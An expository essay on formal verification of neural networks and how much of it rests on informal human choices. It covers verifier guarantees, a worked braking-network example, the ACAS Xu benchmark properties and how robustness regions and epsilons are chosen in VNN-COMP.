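# How far formal verification of neural networks rests on informal judgement

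## What a neural network verifier proves and what it takes as given

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, not only on the examples someone has tested. It belongs to formal methods, a branch of computer science in which practitioners write a mathematical model of a system and a mathematical statement of what the system should do, then use an algorithm to check whether the model satisfies the statement. Engineers have long applied these methods to hardware and ordinary programs, but work on neural networks is newer. The field's main public contest, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), began in 2020.

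People want proofs about neural networks because testing can miss errors. A network that reads an image or a handful of sensor values has, for practical purposes, infinitely many possible inputs, so good results on a large sample do not rule out a bad result on an untested input. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, cite a well-known finding by Szegedy and co-authors that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can alter the label that even a very accurate network assigns. If the network detects pedestrians for a car, it is better to find such inputs before the car is on the road.

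A proof can cover every input in a region, but people choose the region, the property to prove about it, and the mathematical description that stands in for the real network. The proof does not show that they chose well. Judging how much of a safety claim rests on proof and how much on those choices requires knowing exactly what a verifier does.

### The verification problem

A feedforward network, the simplest kind, is a function f built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Much of the verification literature focuses on ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each step is elementary arithmetic, and verification is difficult only because there are so many steps.

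A specification is the formal statement to be proved. It consists of an input region P (the precondition) and an output condition Q (the postcondition). *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, gives the usual definition: to verify f with respect to P and Q is to determine whether

for every x, if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

Local robustness fits this form. P is the condition that x lies within a distance epsilon of a given image, and Q is the condition that the network still gives that image's label the highest score. Engineering requirements also fit it, such as those for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that supplied the field's oldest benchmark.

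Nobody can check every x in turn, so a verifier (the program that attempts the proof) looks for a counterexample, an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. The answer SAT, for "satisfiable", means that a counterexample exists. UNSAT means that none does, so the original statement holds. The third possible answer is "unknown", and a verifier that runs out of time is equally inconclusive.

An outsider can easily check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample and looking at the output. UNSAT is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so no single input can confirm it. The competition's rules reflect this difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers generally do not know the true answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation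 must produce a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150.

That penalty is based on the idea of soundness. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, and a complete verifier can prove every true property. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines completeness slightly more strictly, requiring that the tool never return "unknown" and that it report a violation only where there is one. Soundness matters more for safety, because an incomplete tool wastes an engineer's time, while an unsound one can certify a faulty network that is then put on the road.

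Verifiers differ in what their results guarantee. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, is incomplete by design. It computes bounds on the outputs and returns UNSAT if the bounds suffice and "unknown" if they do not. The developers of PyRAT, a French tool, claim that it is sound and complete on ReLU networks, given enough time, in their description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). SobolBox estimates the range of the outputs from the most extreme values it finds at sampled points, so it can return UNSAT even when it has missed a worse point. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". NNV, from Vanderbilt University, includes one method that scales better than its others but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness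 of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) had already distinguished guarantees backed by a mathematical proof from statistical guarantees with an error bound. Readers of a safety document that calls a network "verified" should check which kind of guarantee it means.

### How verifiers search

Solver-based methods encode the network and the specification as constraints and hand them to a general-purpose solver. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) encodes a ReLU neuron that receives z and outputs y as the formula "either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z". Everything else in the network is already linear, so the verification question becomes a linear formula with one either-or per neuron. An algorithm exists that decides every formula of this kind, so a computer could in principle answer any ReLU verification question. A satisfiability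 modulo theories (SMT) solver picks a side of each either-or, tests whether the remaining inequalities have a common solution, and tries another side if they have none. A mixed-integer programming solver expresses the same choice with a variable that must be 0 or 1. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of sides, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that sophisticated solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness.

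Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It starts from the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. Bollig's notes contain a network of three hidden neurons that outputs the larger of two numbers: y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron lies between 0 and 1. The second does too, the third is 0, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the neurons separately, although the first can be large only when x₂ is small. A verifier using this bound to check whether y ever exceeds 1.5 would return "unknown". Splitting the range of x₂ at 0.5 and repeating the calculation on each half gives an upper bound of 1.5 for both, which completes the proof that y never exceeds 1.5.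 Verifiers do this systematically with a method called branch and bound, which splits the problem wherever the bounds are too weak, either by dividing an input's range or by treating the two sides of a ReLU separately.

The two approaches have largely merged. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, replaces plain ranges with linear functions of the inputs, tightens those by gradient ascent on a graphics processor, splits where necessary, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. NNV and SuperSimple begin with a quick search for a counterexample and attempt a proof only if they find none. The networks in the 2026 benchmarks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, in an image classifier. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. Size is still a serious limit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes anything beyond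 a few million neurons as a challenge in practice.

### A braking network

An invented network, small enough to verify by hand, makes the division of labour visible. It decides when a car should brake for an obstacle ahead, and it has two inputs. The distance to the obstacle is d, on a scale where 1 means 100 metres. The speed of the car is v, on a scale where 1 means 40 metres per second. The network computes

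y = ReLU(2v − d) − ReLU(d − 0.5),

and the car brakes when y is positive.

An engineer wants to know that the car brakes whenever the obstacle is near and the car is fast. A verifier cannot process "near" and "fast", so the engineer has to pick numbers for them. Here "near" means d between 0 and 0.2 (up to 20 metres), and "fast" means v between 0.5 and 1 (20 to 40 metres per second, or 72 to 144 kilometres per hour). The output condition is y > 0.

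Bound propagation is enough to prove this property. The quantity 2v − d is smallest when v = 0.5 and d = 0.2, which gives 0.8, and largest when v = 1 and d = 0, which gives 2. It is always positive, so the first ReLU passes it through unchanged. The quantity d − 0.5 never rises above −0.3, so the second ReLU outputs zero. Hence y lies between 0.8 and 2 over the whole region, and "near and fast implies brake" holds. A solver would reach the same result by eliminating cases. Each of the two ReLUs can be active or inactive, which gives four combinations. The region rules out three of them, and in the fourth y equals 2v − d. A counterexample would need 2v − d ≤ 0 and hence, since v ≥ 0.5, d ≥ 1. This contradicts d ≤ 0.2, so the solver would return UNSAT.

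Now lower the speed bound from 0.5 to 0.1, so that the region includes a car rolling along at 4 metres per second. The input d = 0.2, v = 0.1 gives y = 0. The car does not brake, and the verifier returns SAT with that input as its counterexample. It is in fact the only one in the region, since 2v − d reaches zero only at the corner where v is smallest and d is largest. A tester who drew a million random points from the region would almost certainly have missed it. (It also disappears if someone writes y ≥ 0 in place of y > 0, though y = 0 still leaves the brakes off. Small slips in a specification can do that.)

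Only someone who knows what the car is for can tell whether the network or the bound is wrong, because the verifier's output is the same either way. Converted back into metres and seconds, the network's rule for distances up to 50 metres is to brake if the car would reach the obstacle in less than five seconds at its current speed. At 4 metres per second, an obstacle 20 metres away is exactly five seconds away, so the network does not brake. If the engineer intended a five-second margin, the network is fine and the new region is too broad. If the car works in a yard full of people on foot and has to brake for anything within 20 metres, the network is faulty and needs retraining.

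The property that the verifier did prove is also suspect. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second. Braking that starts 20 metres from a stationary obstacle is therefore too late. This network would start braking at 75 metres, but the specification does not require it to. A network that started braking only at 20 metres would satisfy the same specification and get the same UNSAT result, but the car would hit the obstacle.

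### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a model meets its specification, from validation, which gathers evidence that the specification and the model are the right ones. The calculation with the two ReLUs was verification, and the argument about five seconds and 25 metres was validation. (In machine learning, "validation" usually means measuring a network's performance on data held back from training, which is a form of testing.) The difference between verification and validation matters most for certification. Huang and colleagues describe certification as requiring a manufacturer to demonstrate to an authority that a product meets high-level requirements, such as "the car stops in time". A verifier can check a formula such as "y > 0 whenever d ≤ 0.2 and v ≥ 0.5", but no verifier shows that satisfying the formula ensures that the car stops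 in time.

That step is an informal judgement, meaning a choice in the safety argument that none of the argument's proofs establishes. The braking proof takes at least six things as given.

1. The property. The engineer decided that braking is the right response, and that it is the response worth proving something about.
2. The region. Twenty metres and 20 metres per second are round numbers that somebody picked. Images are harder, because a network in use meets only a small part of all possible pixel patterns and there is usually no exact definition of that part. Cordeiro and colleagues report that people mostly approximate it with small neighbourhoods around the training examples.
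3. The translation of the inputs. The value d = 0.2 means 20 metres only if the code in front of the network divides metres by 100. Fit a sensor that reports feet, leave the code alone, and the proof still stands, but it now covers obstacles within about 6 metres.
4. The model of the network. Verifiers usually read a copy of the network in an exchange format, ONNX, and many of them reason with exact real numbers, whereas the computer in the car rounds (it uses floating-point arithmetic).
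5. The verifier. It is a complicated program tuned for speed, and Cordeiro and colleagues consider it commonly intractable to verify such a program itself.
6. The model of the surroundings. The specification concerns a single moment. Whether the car stops depends on its brakes, the road and what the obstacle does next. The tools at VNN-COMP verify networks in this isolated, open-loop sense. Some, such as CORA from Munich, can also analyse the closed loop of network and vehicle together, but then somebody has to supply equations for the vehicle.

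### Two kinds of judgement

More formal work could replace some of these judgements. Trust in the verifier is the clearest case. A verifier can produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program then checks, and researchers have built this for the verifier Marabou. Instead of relying on a model of the network, one can in principle verify the code that actually runs, including its rounding, although software verifiers still struggle with the size of real networks. The meaning of a specification file was also open to interpretation until recently. VNN-LIB, the standard language for such files, had no formal syntax or semantics, and tools had come to use incompatible dialects. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) provides both and formalises the standard in Agda, a proof assistant. ONNX still has no formal semantics, so the VNN-LIB definition explicitly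 leaves the meaning of the network file to be supplied.

A proof checker is also a program, so someone still has to trust it. But using one is real progress, because it is much easier to have good reasons for trusting a small program than a large one.

The other judgements connect a formal statement to the world. A further theorem cannot replace them, because one side of the comparison is not a formula. People use measurements, road tests and experience to judge whether the sensor measures the distance to the obstacle and not to a puddle in front of it, whether 8 metres per second every second is achievable on wet leaves, and whether 20 metres counts as near. Modelling the sensor or the tyres and proving things about the model is often worthwhile, because it turns a vague assumption into an explicit one that others can try to refute. But people then need separate evidence that the model fits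 the sensor or the tyres.

Several of the six items contain judgements of both kinds. In the translation of the inputs, the division by 100 is arithmetic, so one can include it in the specification and prove the property directly in metres. Whether the number that arrives was the true distance in metres has to be established by measurement. The surroundings likewise involve both a proof about the vehicle's equations and track tests that support those equations.

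The property is the hardest thing to move from the second kind to the first, at least for networks that perceive things. For the braking network, someone can write down a candidate rule and argue about it. Bollig points out that the ideal specification for an image classifier would define which pictures show a dog and which show a cat, and that anyone who could write that definition would probably not need the network. So researchers verify a property they can write down, most often robustness. A network can be robust around every picture in a collection and still classify some of the dogs as cats.

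## Where the safety properties come from

Most ordinary programs start from a statement of what they should do. A programmer writing a sorting routine knows in advance that the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. That requirement translates easily into a formula that a verifier can check the code against. *Formal Specification* (van Lamsweerde, 2000) describes how engineers working on larger systems refine a high-level goal into requirements on the software and assumptions about its surroundings, then design components to satisfy them, so that each level serves as the specification for the one below.

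A learned network usually has no such level above it. Cordeiro and colleagues summarise the traditional view that people use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for getting from one to the other. Bollig's example of telling dogs from cats is such a case, so a team trains a network on labelled pictures. The website Logical Hacking points out that industrial standards, such as EN 50128 for safety, usually rely on source code that an assessor can compare with a specification. A trained network has no human-readable code of that kind, which makes it awkward to certify.

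### Can a learned task have a specification?

In *Formal verification of neural networks?*, and again in a 2022 talk, Leucker (2020) argues that machine learning is popular because the tasks people use it on have no formal specification, and that this makes traditional verification inappropriate. People typically demand validation instead. He still sees a use for formal methods. Formal evidence that someone has built the right system would require people to formalise requirements that have so far been informal, and he presents a technique for checking individual properties of recurrent networks (which process sequences) as one way to find out whether a network has learned the right thing.

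The argument works for image classifiers but not for all neural networks. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, include general-purpose programming in their survey of what networks are used for. A network trained to sort has the same complete specification as any other sorting program. ACAS Xu is another exception. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the ACAS Xu benchmark, reports that the system's developers already had a large table mapping sensor measurements to advisories. They trained networks to replace the table because it took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware.

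Seshia and colleagues largely agree with Leucker about perception. They consider it very hard, if not impossible, to specify a task that mimics human perception, so they propose specifying the system around the network. For a car with automatic emergency braking, the requirement is that whenever the car is moving, its distance to every object exceeds some minimum Δ. One can write this in temporal logic, a standard language for statements about behaviour over time, without defining a pedestrian. In a later talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Seshia showed two mistakes by the image classifier in such a braking system, only one of which affected safety. A specification of the classifier alone would give no reason to treat them differently.

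This gives verification a target but doesn't produce a specification for the network. Seshia and colleagues concede that the constraints they derive from the system's requirement only show where to search for counterexamples. Someone must also choose Δ and model the surroundings.

Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, offer a different reply, which is to borrow partial requirements from whatever people do know about the task. One of their networks predicts the next state of a damped pendulum. Nobody needs to state the right prediction to know that the pendulum's energy E must not increase, so they verify

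E(next state) ≤ E(current state).

Another of their specifications accounts for some mistakes being worse than others. It sets a distance between labels, small for hamster and mouse and larger for labels in different categories, and limits the expected distance between the network's answer and the true label. A third limits the error in the total computed by a program that adds up handwritten amounts.

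These requirements are useful, and they weaken the claim that learned tasks leave nothing to verify. But they are necessary, not sufficient, for a good network. For example, a network that always predicts that the pendulum stops immediately where it is satisfies the energy inequality, because stopping removes all the kinetic energy and leaves the height unchanged. Leucker is therefore right that a complete specification is usually missing, although verification can proceed without one, as his critics say. People still have to decide which partial properties are worth proving.

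### Three families of property

Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties in use into geometric properties, hyperproperties and domain-specific properties. Who decides the content of a property, and on what grounds, differs a good deal between these families.

Geometric properties rely on distances between inputs, not on what the inputs mean. Local robustness is the main one. A related property, local equivalence, requires two networks to give similar outputs on the same input, which is useful when one is meant to replace the other. The content of these properties depends on the input points, the distance measure and the tolerance, which the researcher running the verifier usually chooses, often with little justification. Katz and colleagues tested robustness on one ACAS Xu network at five points they call arbitrary, using five distances from 0.01 to 0.1. The network was robust at every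 distance for three of the points, but for the other two robustness failed somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05. How much robustness is enough depends on the point, and they expected that people would have to set an acceptable threshold for each one.

Hyperproperties compare several runs of the network, so showing that one fails takes at least two runs, whereas a single run can violate an ordinary property. This definition, from Seshia and colleagues' survey, is more precise than Cordeiro and colleagues' description of hyperproperties as guarantees for any input, including inputs far from the data. Local robustness is an ordinary property because its centre point is fixed, so a single nearby input can violate it. Global robustness is a hyperproperty because it requires similar outputs for every pair of nearby inputs. Katz and colleagues checked it by encoding two copies of the network, which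 doubles the number of ReLUs, and succeeded only on small networks.

Monotonicity is an easier hyperproperty to justify. If two loan applicants differ only in income, the one who earns more should not do worse. The braking network from the previous section has a monotonicity property too: if it brakes at some distance and speed, it also brakes at any shorter distance and any higher speed. Nobody has to put a number on "near" or "fast" to state this. (A network that never brakes also satisfies it, unfortunately.)

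Fairness properties depend on legal and policy decisions about which attributes count as sensitive and which people count as similar. An engineer can implement these decisions but cannot derive them from measurements. Individual fairness requires similar outputs for similar people. Demographic parity requires the probability of an outcome to be independent of a sensitive attribute. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same if the person's sensitive attribute had been different, so it also needs a causal model of how that attribute affects the other variables.

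Domain-specific properties use the meaning of the inputs and outputs, and usually specify permitted intervals for each. People who know the application choose these properties. Cordeiro and colleagues attribute the ACAS Xu properties to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. Those engineers are about as good a source as one could hope for, so the benchmark is a good place to see how much judgement a domain-specific property still contains.

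### ACAS Xu property 3, from English to numbers

ACAS Xu gives horizontal manoeuvre advice to unmanned aircraft. The advice originally came from a table, produced by an optimisation that weighed the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. The table was replaced by 45 neural networks that take up less than three megabytes, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction in which it lies, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

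Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is "directly ahead" and "moving towards the ownship", the aircraft that carries the system. Katz and colleagues' appendix turns this description of the intruder into the following region.

| Quantity | In the English sentence | In the formal property |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | not mentioned | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
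| Direction of intruder | directly ahead | −0.06 to 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees either side |
| Intruder's relative heading | towards the ownship | at least 3.10 radians, within 2.4 degrees of head-on |
| Ownship's speed | not mentioned | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | not mentioned | at least 960 feet per second |
| τ and previous advisory | not mentioned | 42 of the 45 combinations |

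The output condition comes from the sentence, given the convention that the lowest score wins. The sentence also gives the directions around which two of the intervals lie, because 0 radians is straight ahead and a relative heading of π radians means that the aircraft face each other. The engineers supplied everything else, and the appendix gives the numbers without reasons.

Some of the choices are odd. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder flying almost head-on has a heading just below π or just above −π, depending on which way it deviates. The condition "at least 3.10" covers only the first case. The engineers could have included both, since property 6 combines two separate intervals for the intruder's direction.

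The property excludes the three networks for which the previous advisory was clear of conflict and τ is 60, 80 or 100 seconds. Allowing clear of conflict there makes sense, because the aircraft will have passed each other long before they reach the same height. But the same is true when the previous advisory was a turn, and the property does apply to those networks. The most likely explanation is that the engineers already knew how the system behaves in these cases and wrote the property to match that behaviour.

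The distance and the speeds matter most in Property 3. Two aircraft flying at each other at 980 and 960 feet per second close the gap at 1,940 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet they meet in about 0.93 seconds. The strongest advisory turns the aircraft by 3 degrees per second, so even an immediate strong turn moves it only about 22 feet sideways before they meet. The property therefore rules out a "clear of conflict" advisory only in the last second before a possible collision, when the advice hardly matters. A network could give that advisory at 2,000 feet, or at 10,000, and still satisfy the property.

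The property still has a purpose. Katz and colleagues present their properties as checks that the system avoids unnecessary turns, that its alerting regions contain no inconsistent alerts, and that strong alerts do not appear when τ is high. An island of "clear of conflict" directly in front of the aircraft would be a serious inconsistency, and the proof rules one out in this region. But a reader who sees only the English sentence and the word "verified" will probably imagine a much larger guarantee.

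### What the solver found

The appendix lists ten properties, although Cordeiro and colleagues count nine. Katz and colleagues checked four of them on most of the networks and the other six on one network each.

| Property | Requirement, in brief | Distance in feet | Networks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict at most 1,500 | over 55,947 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
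| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict is not the worst option | over 55,947 | 36 | 1 proved, 35 failed |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 1,500–1,800 | 42 | all proved |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not clear of conflict | 1,500–1,800 | 42 | all proved |
| 5 | Near intruder from the left: strong right | 250–400 | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 12,000–62,000 | 1 | proved |
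| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0–60,760 | 1 | timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 0–60,760 | 1 | failed |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 2,000–7,000 | 1 | proved |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: clear of conflict | 36,000–60,760 | 1 | proved |

Of 171 checks, the solver proved 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. These five included property 7, the only property that covered a network's whole input space.

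The two failed properties led to opposite decisions. Property 8 failed on an input where the network disagreed with the original table, a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but this was "later determined to be acceptable behavior". The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away.

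That explanation may well be right, but people still had to decide whether the network or the property was at fault, as they did with the braking network. For property 8 they had the table to compare against, but for property 2 Katz and colleagues report only the conclusion and the bias behind it, with no test that the behaviour had to pass to count as acceptable. Without an independent standard, it is easy to excuse a failure by deciding that the requirement was never important.

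### Why a good list of properties is hard to write

Van Lamsweerde, writing about conventional software, thought that a correct specification was probably as difficult to write as a correct program. A good specification has to state the right problem, contain no contradictions, have only one reasonable interpretation, cover enough to secure the higher-level goal, and leave out anything irrelevant. A specification for a neural network can easily fall short on each of these.

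Safety properties can contain contradictions. For example, strict global robustness requires a classifier to give the same label to any two inputs within a small distance of each other. If the input space is connected, no classifier that uses more than one label can satisfy this, because the label has to change somewhere, and inputs on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together. Katz and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing scores instead of labels. Cordeiro and colleagues mention another solution, confidence-based robustness, which tolerates changes of label near the decision boundary. Someone then has to decide how confident a network must be before the requirement applies.

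The wording in the table above is ambiguous. "Near" means 250 to 400 feet in property 5, while "nearby" means 2,000 to 7,000 feet in property 9. "Sufficiently far away" starts at 12,000 feet, "far away" at 36,000 and "distant" at almost 56,000. Each choice may be sensible in its own context, but nobody could recover the numbers from the words. Van Lamsweerde argues that specifications in general are "never formal in the first place". People must first work out what they want in ordinary language, then use ordinary language again to explain what each symbol in the formula refers to. They could define the symbols with further formulas, but those would contain symbols that need explaining too, so at some point the explanation has to be informal.

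He also observes that people rarely document the reasons for their modelling choices. If an operator wanted to use the ACAS Xu networks on a slower aircraft, nobody could tell from the numbers 980 and 960 alone whether property 3 should change, or how.

Completeness is the most serious difficulty. Van Lamsweerde calls a specification complete when its properties together suffice to establish the higher-level goal. For ACAS Xu the goal is that aircraft don't collide, and none of the ten properties mentions a collision. They are open-loop properties, so they leave out what happens when an aircraft follows the advice. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work on safe regions for the table-based system, in order to verify that following the networks' advice does avoid collisions. (Later researchers did study the closed loop, and found failures.)

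The listed properties also leave most inputs unconstrained. Only five of the 45 networks have a property written specifically for them, and the other 40 have at most properties 1 to 4. If the ranges in property 7 are the full input space, properties 1 and 2 apply to about one part in 5,000 of its volume and property 3 to about one part in 40 million. Property 4 applies only when the two headings are exactly equal, so its region has zero volume. Volume is a crude measure, since most of the space represents distant aircraft that pose no danger. But one of those 40 networks could satisfy all four properties and still give terrible advice about an intruder one mile away and approaching at moderate speed.

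Adding more properties helps, but nothing in the list shows when there are enough. For ACAS Xu, even if each network were required to agree with the table everywhere, someone would still have to decide the right answer between entries, because the table is discrete. Katz and colleagues also report that a network's smooth outputs can sometimes outperform the table, and requiring exact agreement would count those improvements as errors.

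Imperfect properties are still worth checking. Van Lamsweerde notes that even wrong specifications often expose problems in the original requirements. If the engineers were right to accept the failures, Property 2 was a bad requirement, but checking it still showed how widespread the networks' bias towards the previous advisory was.

### Why robustness became the default

*Reluplex* ends with the claim that success on ACAS Xu shows the technique's potential for real-world networks, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) repeats it for networks that process images. The claim is reasonable for solvers but less convincing for specifications, because ACAS Xu is unusually easy to specify. It has five inputs, each with a name and a unit, so an engineer can turn "directly ahead" into an interval. An image classifier may have thousands of inputs, each the brightness of one pixel, and no interval for a single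 pixel corresponds to anything an engineer would say about pedestrians.

Robustness avoids this problem because people can state it without knowing the task. They need a network, some example inputs and a measure of distance, so the same formula works for photographs, loan applications and aircraft. The examples replace the missing rule. A person has already decided that a particular picture shows a dog, and robustness extends that decision to every picture close enough to it. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a network can't learn this property from data alone, since it concerns inputs that are not in the data.

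In 2019, Qin and colleagues wrote that verification was still mainly limited to properties of this type.

Robustness is convenient, but it reflects very little of what anyone wants from the network. A network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust. Robustness treats all changes of label alike, although Qin and colleagues point out that it is probably acceptable for a self-driving car to mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. Distance in pixels is also a poor guide to meaning, because moving a car slightly to the left within a picture can change many pixels without changing the right answer.

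Seshia and colleagues conclude that robustness is not enough by itself and propose a version closer to the application. Let s describe a scene by its contents, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and let R(s) be the picture that a rendering program makes of it. Semantic robustness requires that

if s and s′ are similar scenes, then f(R(s)) and f(R(s′)) are similar outputs.

A requirement stated in terms of scene features is better, because a road engineer can judge a change such as "the same car, half a metre further left". But someone has to choose which features describe a scene, and the guarantee covers only pictures that the renderer can produce from them, which excludes foggy scenes if the renderer can't draw fog.

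Even the short formula for plain robustness leaves several choices open. Seshia's talk breaks robustness into which perturbations count as valid, the distance they must stay within and what change in output counts as a failure, and he notes that there is no uniform way to define the adversary. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which he co-wrote, ranks finding a suitable formalisation of the system, its environment and its specification among the biggest challenges in verifying AI systems. The standard requirement for the output is that the label must not change, but there is no standard way to decide which inputs around a picture should count as the same picture.

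## Choosing the region of inputs

Under local robustness, inputs within a distance ε of a reference input x̂ count as the same picture. Before a verifier can start, someone has to choose the reference inputs, the distance measure and ε, and decide which label is correct.

### Four choices in one formula

The inputs within ε of x̂ form a ball, whose shape depends on the distance measure. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value, so an L∞ ball around a picture contains every picture made by changing the brightness of any number of pixels by at most ε each. L0 distance counts the pixels that differ, regardless of how much. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, so a few large changes can produce the same distance as many small ones. L0 is the more natural measure for dust on a lens, which alters a few pixels completely, and L∞ for a slightly dimmer lamp, which alters every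 pixel a little.

The choice usually follows convention. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) adopts L∞ "following other research". L∞ is also convenient because the ball is a box with one interval per pixel, which is what bound propagation starts from. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a method for L0 robustness and tests most networks with three to six changed pixels. It tests two networks with only three, partly because even three made the method rely heavily on a slow solver, and partly because earlier papers had done the same.

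The label treated as correct can come from the network or from a person. The definition in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* requires only that the network give the same answer throughout the ball as it gives at the centre. This needs no human label, but a network that consistently classifies a dog as a cat satisfies it. Using the dataset's label makes a proof more useful if the label is right, but if the label is wrong, the proof shows that the network gives a wrong answer throughout the ball. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) give an example of imperfect data from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which a test image labelled 7 meets their verified criterion for the digit 1.

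### Known pictures as a stand-in for the world

Reference inputs from a dataset stand in for the inputs that the network will receive in use, because nobody can write down that full set. Cordeiro and colleagues call it the data manifold. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, which no camera will produce, so there is no reason to require anything of the network on them. A specification should therefore cover only the manifold.

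Small balls around known examples are a sensible place to start. A photograph in the dataset is certainly on the manifold, a copy with imperceptible changes almost certainly deserves the same label, and nothing else in the input space comes with an answer attached. The trouble is how little the balls cover. Geng and colleagues, who call the approach "data as specification", report that on MNIST the neighbourhoods of the training images cover 0% of the test images. (Regions that they defined by which of the network's neurons are active covered up to 84%.)

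In one example, the training image closest to a test image of a 1 has an altered copy that the network classifies as an 8. The copy is within a distance of 0.2 of the training image, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, so any ball that a verifier can certify around the training image must have a radius below 0.2. The test image is much further away than that. Even if someone certified a ball around every training image, an ordinary new picture of a 1 like this one would fall outside all of them.

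Researchers draw a more general result from such proofs by counting them. A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and that a verifier can prove robust. Ladner and colleagues include figures for a network trained to resist changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labels 83.54% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and its certified accuracy is 66.04%. If future pictures resemble the test pictures, the network will label about two thirds of them correctly even after changes of that size.

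The two-thirds figure is a statistical estimate, though each item in the count is a proof. It does not identify which future pictures belong to the two thirds. Finding out would require running the verifier on each new picture, and for these figures it was allowed up to 1,000 seconds per picture. Even then, the verifier could prove only that the label is constant around the new picture, because nobody has yet said what the right label is.

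Verifying a network over its whole input space is feasible when there are few inputs and each has a meaning. In the cersyve benchmark from the 2026 competition, the controllers to be verified have between two and six state variables, and the region is the entire bounded state space. According to its proposers, most existing benchmarks cover only a small set around data samples or a part of the state space. Covering the whole space is not feasible for CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 colour values and almost all possible images are random noise.

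### Where the epsilons come from

Ordinary image files record brightness in steps from 0 to 255, which is why so many epsilons are fractions with a denominator of 255. A change of 1/255 is one step, the smallest that such a file can record. The epsilons in the 2026 competition otherwise have little in common.

| Benchmark | Permitted change | Basis given in the competition report |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | every colour value, by up to 1/255 | none, but proposers filtered the images by difficulty |
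| Traffic signs | every pixel, by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | none; three random images per network |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 2 to 16 sensor inputs, by 5% to 40% | none; random points from a test set |
| VGGNet-16, photographs | from one pixel to all 150,528 inputs | random choice of pixels |
| Electricity grid | the load on the grid | proposers tuned it until a simple attack no longer easily succeeded |

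Where the proposers state a criterion for choosing images, it is mainly difficulty. For the vision transformers, they discarded every image on which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and every image that a simple verifier could easily prove. For CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, they again removed the easy proofs but kept a small proportion of images with known counterexamples (around 18%) to catch unsound tools. This is the right way to design a contest between verifiers, because queries that every tool can answer don't help to rank the tools. But it means that the share of properties proved in the competition can't be used to judge how robust the networks are.

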